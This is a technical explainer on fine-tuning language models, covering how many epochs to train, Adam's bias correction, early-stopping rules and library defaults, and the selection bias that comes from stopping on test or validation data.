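A failed run ends with a score no better than always guessing the most common label would get. It does no better on its own training data, so the problem is not overfitting. In the failed RTE runs that Mosbach and colleagues examined, training loss stayed near 0.69 throughout, which is the loss of a model that gives each of the two labels a probability of one half.

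A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a weight changed slightly, and the program computes it backwards from the output layer. In a failed run, the gradients were large in the top layers but almost vanished in the lower ones, so most of the network barely changed. A successful run also began with small gradients, but they started to grow after about 70 updates and ended nearly a hundred times as large as in the failed run.

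Another explanation was catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned in pretraining. Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful models and put the pretrained weights back one layer at a time, from the top down. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability to predict hidden words. The successful models had also forgotten something, but much less. Since the failed models had never learned the new task, they concluded that the optimization problem caused the forgetting. Checkpoint selection cannot fix such a run, because none of its checkpoints has learned the task.

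Part of the cause was a missing step in the optimizer. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradients and another, $v_t$, of their squares, and moves each weight in proportion to $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. The standard version of Adam corrects for this, which amounts to multiplying the learning rate by

$$c_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

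where $\beta_1$ is usually 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.999. This bias correction makes early updates smaller. The factor is 0.15 at update 10, 0.22 at update 47 and 0.61 at update 468, and it reaches 0.98 by update 3,120. The version of Adam released with BERT left the correction out. In a three-epoch run on RTE, for the same averages, that makes an update 4.6 times as large at the peak of the schedule and still 1.6 times as large at the end.

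Zhang and colleagues found that this version had spread to several widely used libraries. They fine-tuned the larger BERT with and without the correction, using 50 seeds on each of four small datasets. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. The correction sharply reduced the spread between runs on all four datasets. On the full MNLI, a much larger inference dataset, it made no difference, because most updates there come after the factor has approached one.

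A good learning-rate schedule can replace bias correction. In *Simplifying Adam*, Laing and Orvieto (2025) pretrained a language model of 160 million parameters with and without the correction. The results were equally good with a warm-up, a decaying schedule and a well-chosen learning rate. With a constant rate and the usual values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, leaving out the correction made the results worse. They describe it as a hidden warm-up, which explains why it mattered so much for BERT, whose explicit warm-up on RTE lasted only 47 updates. Mosbach and colleagues likewise found that training longer with a smaller learning rate made fine-tuning much more stable. Current libraries generally include bias correction, so its omission now matters mainly to people who rerun old code or compare their results with old scores.

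### Three epochs against longer training

Mosbach and colleagues combined the two remedies into a new recipe. They kept the peak learning rate of 0.00002, switched on bias correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of validation scores at the end of training over 25 seeds, with the best run in brackets. Scores are accuracy for RTE, F1 for MRPC and a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100 for CoLA.

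| Recipe | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 epochs, no bias correction | 50.9 ± 4.5 (67.5) | 84.0 ± 3.9 (91.2) | 45.6 ± 25.6 (64.6) |
| 20 epochs, bias correction | 67.3 ± 2.7 (71.1) | 90.3 ± 0.8 (91.7) | 62.1 ± 1.8 (65.3) |

The mean on RTE rose by 16.4 points, but the best run gained only 3.6. On MRPC and CoLA, the best runs gained less than a point. We can't attribute the higher means to longer training alone, because the recipes also differ in bias correction. In a larger set of 450 RTE runs, both changes helped and the combination worked best.

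In ten successful RTE runs of 20 epochs, the long budget did not cause overfitting as measured by validation accuracy, which fluctuated but did not decline even when training loss had fallen to about 0.00001. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that training to almost zero loss is desirable on small datasets. Their evidence is about accuracy, and validation loss could have risen in the same runs for the reasons given earlier. Their conference slides advise "Don't fix number of epochs a priori!", but their recipe also uses a fixed budget, which is longer.

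Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they used bias correction in both the short and the long runs. They split the original validation sets in half, then chose checkpoints on one half and tested on the other. For the longer runs, they tried up to five lengths between 200 and 3,200 updates and kept the one with the best mean validation score over eight seeds. They then trained 20 new models at that length. They evaluated every run ten times, so longer training didn't offer more checkpoints to choose from. The table gives mean test scores and standard deviations for some of their datasets.

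| Dataset | Training examples | Three epochs | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | All | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 72.3 ± 1.9 |
| MRPC | All | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| CoLA | All | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 62.4 ± 1.7 |
| MRPC | 1,000 | 80.5 ± 3.3 | 83.8 ± 2.1 |
| CoLA | 1,000 | 45.9 ± 1.6 | 48.8 ± 1.4 |
| QNLI | 1,000 | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 81.4 ± 0.9 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |

On RTE, longer training added 2.8 points, compared with 16.4 in the other experiment. The two studies differ in batch size, checkpoint selection and test data, but the contrast suggests that much of the larger gain came from bias correction. On the full MRPC and CoLA datasets, longer training lowered the mean score by less than the spread between seeds. With 1,000 training examples from each task, it raised the mean by about three points.

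The number of updates explains part of this pattern. With the study's batch size of 32, three epochs give 96 updates on 1,000 examples, compared with 234 on RTE, 345 on MRPC and 804 on CoLA. Longer training helped most where three epochs gave the fewest updates, but this isn't a complete explanation, since MRPC's budget is not much larger than RTE's. Zhang and colleagues found no training length that suited every task and recommended tuning the length when fine-tuning is unstable.

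An alternative to longer training is to replace the weights of the top few layers with random ones before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the theory that those layers had specialized too much in the pretraining task. With three epochs, it gave 72.6% on RTE, about the same as longer training with the original weights. Doing both gave 73.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated the older remedy of restarting training and keeping the best run. They repeatedly drew samples from their 50 trained models and recorded the test score of the model with the best validation score in each sample. The expected validation score kept rising with more restarts, but the expected test score eventually fell because the selection began to overfit the validation half. They recommended five or ten restarts, which was enough once they had corrected the optimizer.

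### Budgets for newer encoders

The experiments above used models from 2018 and 2019. Developers of newer models of the same type, called encoders, mostly tune the number of epochs along with other settings. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced the encoder *ModernBERT*, tried 1, 2 and 3 epochs on RTE and two much larger datasets, and 2, 5 and 10 on the other tasks. It chose three epochs on RTE for both sizes of the model, but on MRPC it chose ten for the smaller model and two for the larger. All runs used early stopping, so these numbers are upper limits.

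For its encoders, *Seq vs Seq* (2025) searched over 1 to 4 epochs on RTE and 2, 5, 10 or 12 on most other tasks. It tried 160 combinations of epochs, learning rate, batch size and weight decay per model and reported the best score on each task. *NeoBERT* (2025) describes a limit of ten epochs on every task, with early stopping after 15 evaluations without improvement. At a batch size of 8, those 15 evaluations span about one and a half epochs on RTE.

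These counts are a poor guide for fine-tuning a pretrained model directly on RTE, because all three teams started from models they had already fine-tuned on MNLI, which has hundreds of thousands of inference examples. When Zhang and colleagues added this step with BERT, test accuracy after three epochs on RTE rose from 69.5% to 81.8%, a gain more than four times as large as the one from longer training.

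### Budgets for large generative models

The same question arises in supervised fine-tuning of large generative models, although there the model learns to predict whole answers token by token. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. They trained separate runs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, so they did not have to compare checkpoints from the middle of a long run.

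Validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs in every case, then rose steadily. Answer quality, scored by an automated judge built for each task, held steady or improved through eight epochs, but other abilities declined. One version of Qwen3-8B trained on customer-support data scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows explicit instructions. O'Neill and colleagues therefore recommend about two epochs, chiefly to protect abilities that the task's own test doesn't measure. This loss may not matter to someone who needs a model only to label pairs of sentences.

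They also trained on 10,000 and 15,000 examples. More data lowered the loss but left the best number of epochs near two, even though each epoch contained two or three times as many updates. Results in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), from models fine-tuned on programming problems, hint instead that the number of updates matters. With half as many training problems, the best epoch moved from the second to the third on one benchmark and from the first to the second on another. Neither result settles whether to count epochs or updates for large models. Both concern the minimum of validation loss, which reflects overconfidence as well as mistakes.

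For long reasoning examples, many more epochs can help. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the budget at 51,200 updates, with one example per update, and varied the number of different examples. They also gave each run its own warm-up and schedule. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on two sets of competition mathematics problems and a set of graduate-level science questions.

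| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Benchmark accuracy stopped improving once the models had almost memorized the training answers. That took about 16 epochs for the two larger models and 8 for the smallest, which then got much worse. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop adding epochs. Validation loss would have been misleading for Olmo3-7B, because it rose while benchmark accuracy improved.

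Part of the gain comes from the model finishing more of its answers. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. A classifier always gives an answer, so it can't improve in this way. The result shows that making many passes over a small dataset isn't always harmful, but it doesn't justify training for 32 epochs on RTE.

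### A theoretical case for few epochs

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, try to explain why a few epochs are often enough. They study a very wide transformer whose weights move only slightly during fine-tuning. In that case, the fine-tuned model is approximately a linear function of the change in its weights:

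$$f_{\text{FT}} \approx f_{\text{PT}} + \Delta\theta\,\nabla f_{\text{PT}}$$

Here $f_{\text{PT}}$ is the pretrained model and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights. The error after $\tau$ updates then has an upper bound with three parts. One comes from what the model has not yet learned, another from noise in the labels that it has learned by mistake, and the third from the gradual failure of the linear approximation. The best stopping time balances them by minimizing an expression of the form

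$$\frac{C}{\epsilon\tau} + g(\tau)$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is the learning rate and $g(\tau)$ never decreases as training continues. The first term falls with more training. A pretrained model that already lies close to the target function also puts a lower ceiling on the useful training time, so there is less reason to continue.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. The model must predict a number and minimize squared error, whereas a classifier minimizes cross-entropy. Training must use plain gradient descent with a very small learning rate, and the linear approximation must be able to represent the gap between the pretrained model and the target. Plain gradient descent uses the whole training set for every update, so each epoch is one update, and the theory can't be used to choose between counting epochs and counting updates. The linear approximation also leaves out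 the failed runs described above, which were the main reason BERT did so badly on RTE with three epochs.

Sun and Raskutti used GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) to test a different prediction of the theory, about which tasks need the most training examples. As predicted, performance on RTE improved more slowly with added data than performance on the other two classification tasks. This result supports the theory in general, but not any particular number of epochs. In practice, nobody can calculate the best stopping time, because it depends on the unknown target function and the noise in the labels. Sun and Raskutti recommend holding out a validation set and stopping when its loss no longer improves.

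### Schedules that leave the length open

That advice conflicts with a schedule that requires the last update to be fixed in advance. *Adaptive Fine-Tuning of Transformer-Based Language Models for Named Entity Recognition* (Stollenwerk, 2022) avoids this conflict by using validation loss to decide when the decay starts. The learning rate rises for two epochs and then stays constant until validation loss increases. The rate then falls to zero over seven epochs. If validation loss reaches a new minimum during the decay, the constant rate resumes. The run ends only after a complete decay without improvement.

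Stollenwerk compared this method with fixed budgets of 5 and 20 epochs for finding names in text, using five seeds and training sets of different sizes. On the full English dataset, the larger BERT reached an F1 of 0.918 with 5 epochs, 0.920 with 20 and 0.921 with the adaptive schedule, which took about 11 epochs. On 0.5% of the data, all five runs of 5 epochs failed, while 20 epochs gave 0.327 and the adaptive schedule 0.611. The adaptive runs lasted 49 epochs on average there, so a fixed budget of 50 might have done as well, but the adaptive schedule didn't require anyone to choose that number in advance.

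Another solution comes from pretraining. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it to zero over the last tenth. To evaluate an earlier point, they copy the model at that point in the constant phase and train the copy with its own decay. In fine-tuning, the same method would let researchers compare several run lengths fairly using one long run and a short extra run for each length.

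Leaving out the decay is riskier. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight epochs on the customer-support data with a constant learning rate and compared it with a run that used the usual decay. Validation loss was almost the same, at 0.13 and 0.14, but the model trained with the constant rate scored 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the other model, and also did worse on the fine-tuning task. Validation loss alone would not have revealed these differences, though the comparison involved only one pair of runs.

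## Setting an early-stopping rule: measure, frequency, patience and restoring the best checkpoint

With early stopping, the experimenter still plans an upper limit for the run. During training, the program repeats a short routine:

1. Every $k$ updates, compute the chosen measure on the validation set.
2. If the measure beats its best value so far by more than $\delta$, save the weights as the new best checkpoint and set a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
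3. If the counter has reached the patience $p$, end the run. Otherwise, continue training, up to the planned limit.
4. Load the best checkpoint.

Some widely used programs skip the last step unless the user asks for it.

### The settings

The choice of measure matters most, because loss usually starts to worsen before accuracy does. The stopping rule also depends on whether higher or lower values count as better. By default, the Trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library treats lower values as better if the measure's name ends in "loss", and higher values as better otherwise. This default is wrong for perplexity, where lower is better, so Hugging Face sets the direction by hand in its own perplexity example. A user who forgets to do this would keep the checkpoint with the worst perplexity.

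Patience counts evaluations, not epochs, so its effect depends on how often the program evaluates the model. PyTorch Lightning's *early stopping* documentation defines patience as a number of checks without improvement. On RTE with batches of 16, a patience of 2 allows 312 updates without progress if the program evaluates once per epoch, but only about 31 if it evaluates ten times per epoch. A paper therefore has to report both patience and evaluation frequency to describe its stopping rule.

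A patience of 1 is risky on a small validation set. Suppose each epoch truly adds one point of accuracy, and 30 of RTE's 277 validation answers change between right and wrong from one epoch to the next. Measured accuracy will fail to rise after roughly a third of the epochs by chance, and each time a patience of 1 will stop a run that was still improving. With a patience of 2, the chance that neither of the next two checks beats the best score so far is about a fifth.

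The minimum improvement $\delta$ keeps tiny gains from prolonging a run. Its size has to suit the measure. The example in Hugging Face's programming guide *Callbacks* uses 0.001, which can matter when the measure is loss but has no effect when it is accuracy on RTE, where one more correct pair adds 0.0036. A threshold of 0.005 would require two more correct pairs.

Ties are more common with accuracy than with loss, where they are rare. If a tie doesn't count as an improvement, the program keeps the earlier checkpoint and the counter goes up. The Trainer follows this rule, since it requires the measure to improve by more than the threshold. The experimenter could instead prefer the tied checkpoint with the lower loss, or the later one, which has had more of the learning-rate decay.

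### Prechelt's criteria

The simplest rule ends training as soon as validation error rises. *Early Stopping* (Prechelt, 1998) showed that when the error curve is bumpy, this rule can easily end training before the error reaches its lowest point. When a small network was trained on a glass-classification dataset, validation error passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest minimum was at epoch 205, but its error was only 1.1% below that of the first deep minimum, at epoch 45.

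He compared three families of criteria. Let $E_{va}(t)$ be the validation error after epoch $t$ and $E_{opt}(t)$ the lowest validation error up to then. The generalization loss is the percentage by which the current error exceeds that minimum:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right)$$

The criterion $GL_\alpha$ ends the run once $GL(t) > \alpha$. It ignores whether the network is still learning quickly, in which case it may yet recover from a rise. Prechelt therefore measured progress over the last $k$ epochs by comparing the average training error $E_{tr}$ in that stretch with its minimum:

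$$P_k(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\sum_{t'=t-k+1}^{t} E_{tr}(t')}{k\,\min_{t'=t-k+1}^{t} E_{tr}(t')} - 1\right)$$

The criterion $PQ_\alpha$ ends the run once $GL(t)/P_k(t) > \alpha$, so it tolerates a larger rise while training error is falling fast. The last family, $UP_s$, ignores the size of the rise and counts how often it happens. It ends the run after $s$ successive increases:

$$E_{va}(t) > E_{va}(t-k) > \dots > E_{va}(t-sk)$$

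Prechelt evaluated $PQ$ and $UP$ after every five epochs ($k = 5$). Whichever criterion stopped the run, he kept the weights with the lowest validation error.

$UP_s$ is similar to patience but not the same. If the loss goes 0.61, 0.70, 0.69, 0.72, 0.71, a patience of 2 ends the run at the third value, because neither of the last two values beat 0.61. $UP_2$ lets the run continue, because the loss never rises twice in a row. The name "patience" can refer to either rule. In a Julia library that JuliaHub documents, "Patience" means consecutive increases in the loss, as in $UP_s$.

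Prechelt tested 14 criteria on 1,296 training runs, which covered 12 problems and 12 small network designs. Every criterion was tested on every run, so differences between criteria can't come from luckier starting weights. The table shows some of the criteria, with training time and test error relative to $GL_2$. The last column is the share of runs in which the criterion reached the lowest validation error of all 14.

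| Criterion | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $UP_2$ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| $GL_2$ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| $UP_4$ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| $GL_5$ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| $PQ_3$ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

Between the top and bottom rows, test error falls by about 4% and training time rises about fourfold. The 4% is a relative drop in squared error, so it doesn't mean a gain of four accuracy points. Much of the extra time brought no improvement, since runs under $PQ_3$ lasted on average about three times as long as it took to reach the checkpoint they returned.

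Prechelt recommended fast criteria unless a small gain is worth a large increase in training time. He preferred $GL$ for people who make several runs and keep the best, because it more often found the lowest error for the time it took. But the $GL$ criteria did badly on a problem whose examples he had divided in chronological order instead of at random, so they may also do badly when the validation examples are newer than the training examples. A companion paper, *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998), reports generally the same trends when subsets of the data are analysed separately.

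His numbers don't apply directly to fine-tuning. His training method updates the weights only once per epoch, so his 400 epochs are 400 updates, fewer than three epochs on RTE. A three-epoch fine-tuning run would never complete one of his five-epoch stretches, so the criteria make sense only if $k$ counts evaluations. His advice to stop quickly also depends on how long training takes. On a dataset of a few thousand pairs, a fourfold increase in training time is often acceptable, so a slow rule based on accuracy is a reasonable choice.

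### What the software does by default

Hugging Face's Trainer doesn't use early stopping by default. It trains for a fixed three epochs, lowers the learning rate linearly to zero, never evaluates on the validation set, and returns the last weights. Version 5.12 of the library still has the same defaults for epochs, learning rate schedule and evaluation.

Restoring the best checkpoint is a separate option that is off by default. If the user turns it on without naming a measure, the Trainer picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Early stopping is an add-on. Hugging Face's reference documentation, *Callbacks*, lists its default patience as 1 and its default minimum improvement as zero, and states that it depends on the restoring option. The newer guide lists only the measure and the evaluation schedule as required settings, so a user who follows it literally could stop early and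 still get the last weights instead of the best checkpoint.

Together AI's *Early stopping* describes a different rule, used in the company's fine-tuning service for customers. Early stopping is off by default, and validation loss is the only measure available when a customer turns it on. The default patience is 2 evaluations. The first evaluation can set the best value but doesn't count toward the patience limit. In the company's example, a job planned for 120 updates has its lowest loss at update 48, fails to improve at the next two evaluations, and stops at update 72. The customer gets the checkpoint from update 48 and a refund for the remaining 48 updates.

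A Together AI job that reaches its planned end returns the last checkpoint, even if the previous one had a lower loss. With a patience of 2, the best checkpoint is at most one evaluation before the last, because two evaluations without improvement would have ended the run. With a patience of 5, it could be four evaluations before the last.

By default, the Keras library's *EarlyStopping* watches validation loss with a patience of 0 and doesn't restore the best weights. The Weights & Biases tutorial *Examples of Early Stopping in HuggingFace Transformers* includes a Keras snippet that restores the best weights and a PyTorch snippet that never saves them, so readers get different checkpoints depending on which snippet they copy.

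| Program | Measure | Patience | Checkpoint returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, early-stopping add-on | Loss, unless the user names another | 1 | The last, unless the user turns on restoring |
| Together AI | Loss | 2 | The best if the run stopped early, otherwise the last |
| Keras | Loss, unless the user names another | 0 | The last, unless the user turns on restoring |
| Weights & Biases, PyTorch snippet | Whatever the user supplies, lower being better | 10 | The last |

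With a patience of zero, Keras ends the run at the first epoch without improvement, while the PyTorch snippet never ends it.

### One invented run, several results

An invented run shows how much these settings can matter. A model trains on a small two-label dataset with 277 validation examples, the same number as RTE. Training is scheduled for ten epochs with an evaluation after each, and the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero without a warm-up.

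| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 69.0 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 70.4 |

The next table shows the results of five stopping rules on this run. The last column gives the learning rate at the returned checkpoint as a fraction of the peak learning rate.

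| Rule | Run ends after | Epoch returned | Accuracy | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, patience 1, best restored | Epoch 3 | 2 | 66.8% | 80% |
| Loss, patience 1, nothing restored | Epoch 3 | 3 | 67.9% | 70% |
| Accuracy, patience 1, best restored | Epoch 5 | 4 | 69.0% | 60% |
| Accuracy, patience 2, best restored | Epoch 9 | 7 | 70.8% | 30% |
| Fixed budget, last checkpoint | Epoch 10 | 10 | 70.4% | 0% |

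The highest and lowest results differ by 4.0 points, or 11 pairs, although the model, the data and the random seed are the same. A paper could describe any of the first four rows as "we fine-tuned for up to ten epochs with early stopping". The first two rows differ only in whether the user turned on the option to restore the best checkpoint, and few papers would mention that.

If the rule monitors loss, more patience doesn't change which checkpoint the program returns. Even with a patience of 8, it would train for all ten epochs and return epoch 2. If the rule monitors accuracy, raising the patience from 1 to 2 lets the run continue past the dip at epoch 5 and adds 1.8 points. The run then stops after epoch 9 and returns epoch 7, because the two epochs tie and a tie doesn't count as an improvement. If ties counted, the run would reach epoch 10 and return epoch 9.

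These are validation scores, and several of the gaps are tiny. With a patience of 2, the accuracy rule gets one more pair right than the fixed budget, but it selects the epoch by its score on the same 277 pairs.

### How the rule goes wrong

A short patience can end a slow-starting run before it has learned anything. In the successful RTE run that Mosbach and colleagues examined, the gradients began to grow only after about 70 updates. A rule that evaluates every 20 updates with a patience of 2 could have ended that run at update 60. The signs of a run stopped too early are a best checkpoint from the first or second evaluation, accuracy close to the share of the most common label, and a training loss still near 0.69. A failed run looks the same at that point, so the experimenter has to rerun the same seed to its planned end without early stopping to tell them apart. If slow starts are common,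 the experimenter can raise the patience or exempt the first evaluations from the count, as Together AI does by default and Keras allows.

Evaluating too rarely can miss the lowest loss. When the Trainer is set to evaluate at intervals, it does so every 500 updates by default. A three-epoch run on RTE with batches of 16 ends at update 468, before the first scheduled evaluation. On CB, 500 updates take more than 31 epochs. The usual sign of a missed minimum is a loss that is lowest at the first evaluation and only rises afterwards. In the invented run, evaluating only after epochs 3, 6 and 9 would give losses of 0.63, 0.90 and 1.15 and miss the lower loss at epoch 2. The interval between saves matters too, because the program can restore only weights it has saved. If the Trainer evaluates more often than it saves, early stopping also waits for the next save.

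Stopping early also cuts off the end of the learning-rate schedule. In the invented run, the rate is still at 80% of its peak at the checkpoint with the lowest loss. The experimenter can detect this by logging the learning rate at each evaluation and checking its value at the returned checkpoint. The logged value must be the scheduler's current rate, because the Trainer's learning-rate setting holds only the planned peak. If the rate was still high, the experimenter can train again with a schedule that ends at about the chosen epoch and compare the two models on the validation set. Prechelt recommended that, in real applications, people use early stopping only to find a good training time, then retrain from scratch with the validation examples included. On RTE this would add 11% to the training data, but it would leave no validation examples for detecting a failed run.

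The program may also return a different checkpoint from the one the user expects. In *Unexpected behavior of load_best_model_at_end in Trainer*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user who had turned on restoring evaluated the model again after training and found that its loss wasn't the lowest in the log. The user suspected that the program had loaded the latest checkpoint. On the GitHub page of AutoTrain, Hugging Face's tool for fine-tuning through a web form, another user reported that the tool kept the model with the lowest loss even though they had chosen macro-F1 as the measure. A developer replied that settings missing from the underlying program had no effect, and offered to add this one.

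Users can catch both problems by evaluating the returned model on the validation set again, as long as they compare both loss and accuracy with the log. In the invented run, returning epoch 3 by mistake instead of epoch 2 raises accuracy by 1.1 points, which looks like an improvement, but the loss is 0.63 instead of the 0.61 logged for epoch 2.

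## Keeping the data used for stopping apart from the test data

Evaluating the returned model again on the pairs used for stopping shows whether the program loaded the right checkpoint, but the accuracy is still too high as an estimate for new examples. The checkpoint scored best on those pairs partly because it is good and partly by luck, and the luck won't carry over to other pairs. The amount by which this luck inflates the score is called selection bias.

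### How large the bias can be

Suppose ten checkpoints would each get 70% of new sentence pairs right. On RTE's 277 validation pairs, their measured accuracies differ from 70% by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{277}} \approx 0.0275$$

or about 2.8 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the checkpoints made their errors independently, the best of them would therefore score about 74.2%, or 4.2 points too much. The table gives the same calculation, in points, for other numbers of checkpoints and other validation sets, always at a true accuracy of 70%.

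| Validation set | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (56 examples) | 5.2 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| RTE (277) | 2.3 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| SICK (495) | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

These figures are ceilings, because checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors. A pair that the model gets wrong at epoch 5 is usually still wrong at epoch 6. An unusually hard validation set lowers all ten scores together and gives no checkpoint an advantage, so only the pairs on which the checkpoints differ can produce a lucky winner. If any two of $J$ equally accurate checkpoints differ on a share $d$ of the $N$ examples, with one right and the other wrong, the bias is about

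$$b = e_J\sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

where $e_J$ is the expected maximum of $J$ standard normal draws, such as 1.54 for ten. Independent checkpoints with 70% accuracy would differ on 42% of the pairs, or about 116 on RTE. If they differ on only 30, the bias falls from 4.2 to 2.2 points. It is smaller still if one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest, since that one needs less luck to win.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compares the best checkpoint with the last in larger models fine-tuned mostly on mathematics. The best checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher on the questions used to choose it, but only 0.05 points higher on other questions.

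The same luck affects experiments that judge a stopping rule by how far its checkpoint falls short of the best test score in the run. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for small networks and image classifiers. The best test score is the highest of many noisy scores, so part of any shortfall is due to noise.

### Why a fixed budget can be biased too

Training for a fixed number of epochs and reporting the last checkpoint avoids this bias only if nobody chose that number by its score on the same examples. A team that tries 3, 5, 10 and 20 epochs on RTE and reports the highest validation accuracy has picked the best of four scores, which can introduce a bias of up to 2.8 points. Picking the best of many random seeds adds the same kind of bias.

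The problem is older than language models and applies to any tuned setting. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured it on 13 small datasets, using a simple classifier with only two settings to tune. In one procedure, they tuned the settings once on all the data and then estimated the error by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. In the other, they retuned the settings in each round without the examples held out for testing. Tuning on all the data made the error rate look lower on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. In many cases, this gap was about as large as the difference between competing algorithms.

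Cawley and Talbot showed that the bias from reusing test data raises some scores more than others, which makes it more serious. They compared three classifiers that performed about equally well under a sound procedure. When they tuned one on only a few random splits, it did worse than the others because its settings were unreliable. A popular shortcut, which reuses the median settings from the first five splits, hid this weakness because it raised the scores of the least reliable tuning method most.

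Even a training budget copied from an earlier paper can carry some bias if it was chosen after seeing scores on the same benchmark. *FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to "fixed" settings in work with very few examples. The effect is probably small for the customary three epochs, since one round number used for every task can't be fitted closely to 277 pairs.

### Hidden test labels

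The organizers of GLUE and SuperGLUE keep the test labels secret so that nobody can tune a model on them, and they limit how often researchers can submit predictions for scoring. An experiment with 20 seeds and several methods soon exceeds that limit, so many teams report accuracy on the validation set instead. Those scores are biased if the team also used the validation set for early stopping.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) still uses the validation set for both validation and testing in the scores it reproduces on the two benchmarks. *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* (2025) notes that earlier papers commonly reported validation results and cites doubts about the reliability of those results. It instead splits each validation set in two, choosing checkpoints on one half and reporting results on the other.

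### Early stopping on the test examples

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, tested the effect of using the same data for early stopping and for reporting accuracy. They split the RTE validation set into two halves, A and B, and always reported accuracy on B. They used A for early stopping in one condition and B in the other. They fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa for up to 50 epochs with a patience of 10 epochs, and made 20 runs for each entry in the table.

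Besides full fine-tuning, they tried four methods that train only a small part of the model. Adapters add small layers, prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to each layer, LoRA adds small matrices, and BitFit changes only the constant terms in the existing layers.

| Method | Loss, stopped on A | Loss, stopped on B | Accuracy, stopped on A | Accuracy, stopped on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 78.9 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 79.6 |
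| Adapters | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.6 | 66.2 | 57.8 | 67.2 |
| LoRA | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 77.7 |
| BitFit | 70.8 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

For full fine-tuning, stopping on the test half raised reported accuracy by 0.3 points when the rule used accuracy and by nothing when it used loss. With 20 runs and standard deviations of about two points, the 0.3-point gain could easily be chance. For the other methods, stopping on the test half added 1.4 to 9.4 points with accuracy and 0.5 to 8.6 with loss. Accuracy gave the larger gain for every method, as one would expect when the rule picks the maximum of the number being reported.

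The gain for prefix tuning is probably not all selection bias. The standard deviation between its runs rose from 4.9 to 11.4 points, but picking lucky checkpoints from models that all perform near chance would have left the runs with similar scores. More likely, some runs trained long enough to learn the task when stopping was based on B but ended too soon when it was based on A. In that case, the two conditions produced different models as well as different measurements. Chen and colleagues used only one split, so the experiment can't show whether stopping on B would help as much with another.

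Even so, the uneven gains affect comparisons between methods. When accuracy was the stopping measure, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 4.2 points if the stopping and test data were separate, but by only 1.9 if they were not. Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 12 tasks with separate data for stopping and testing. Full fine-tuning had the highest average on the medium-sized and large datasets, but three of the four cheaper methods beat it on the smallest ones. Prefix tuning, which earlier papers had presented as competitive, scored 57.4% on RTE, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning.

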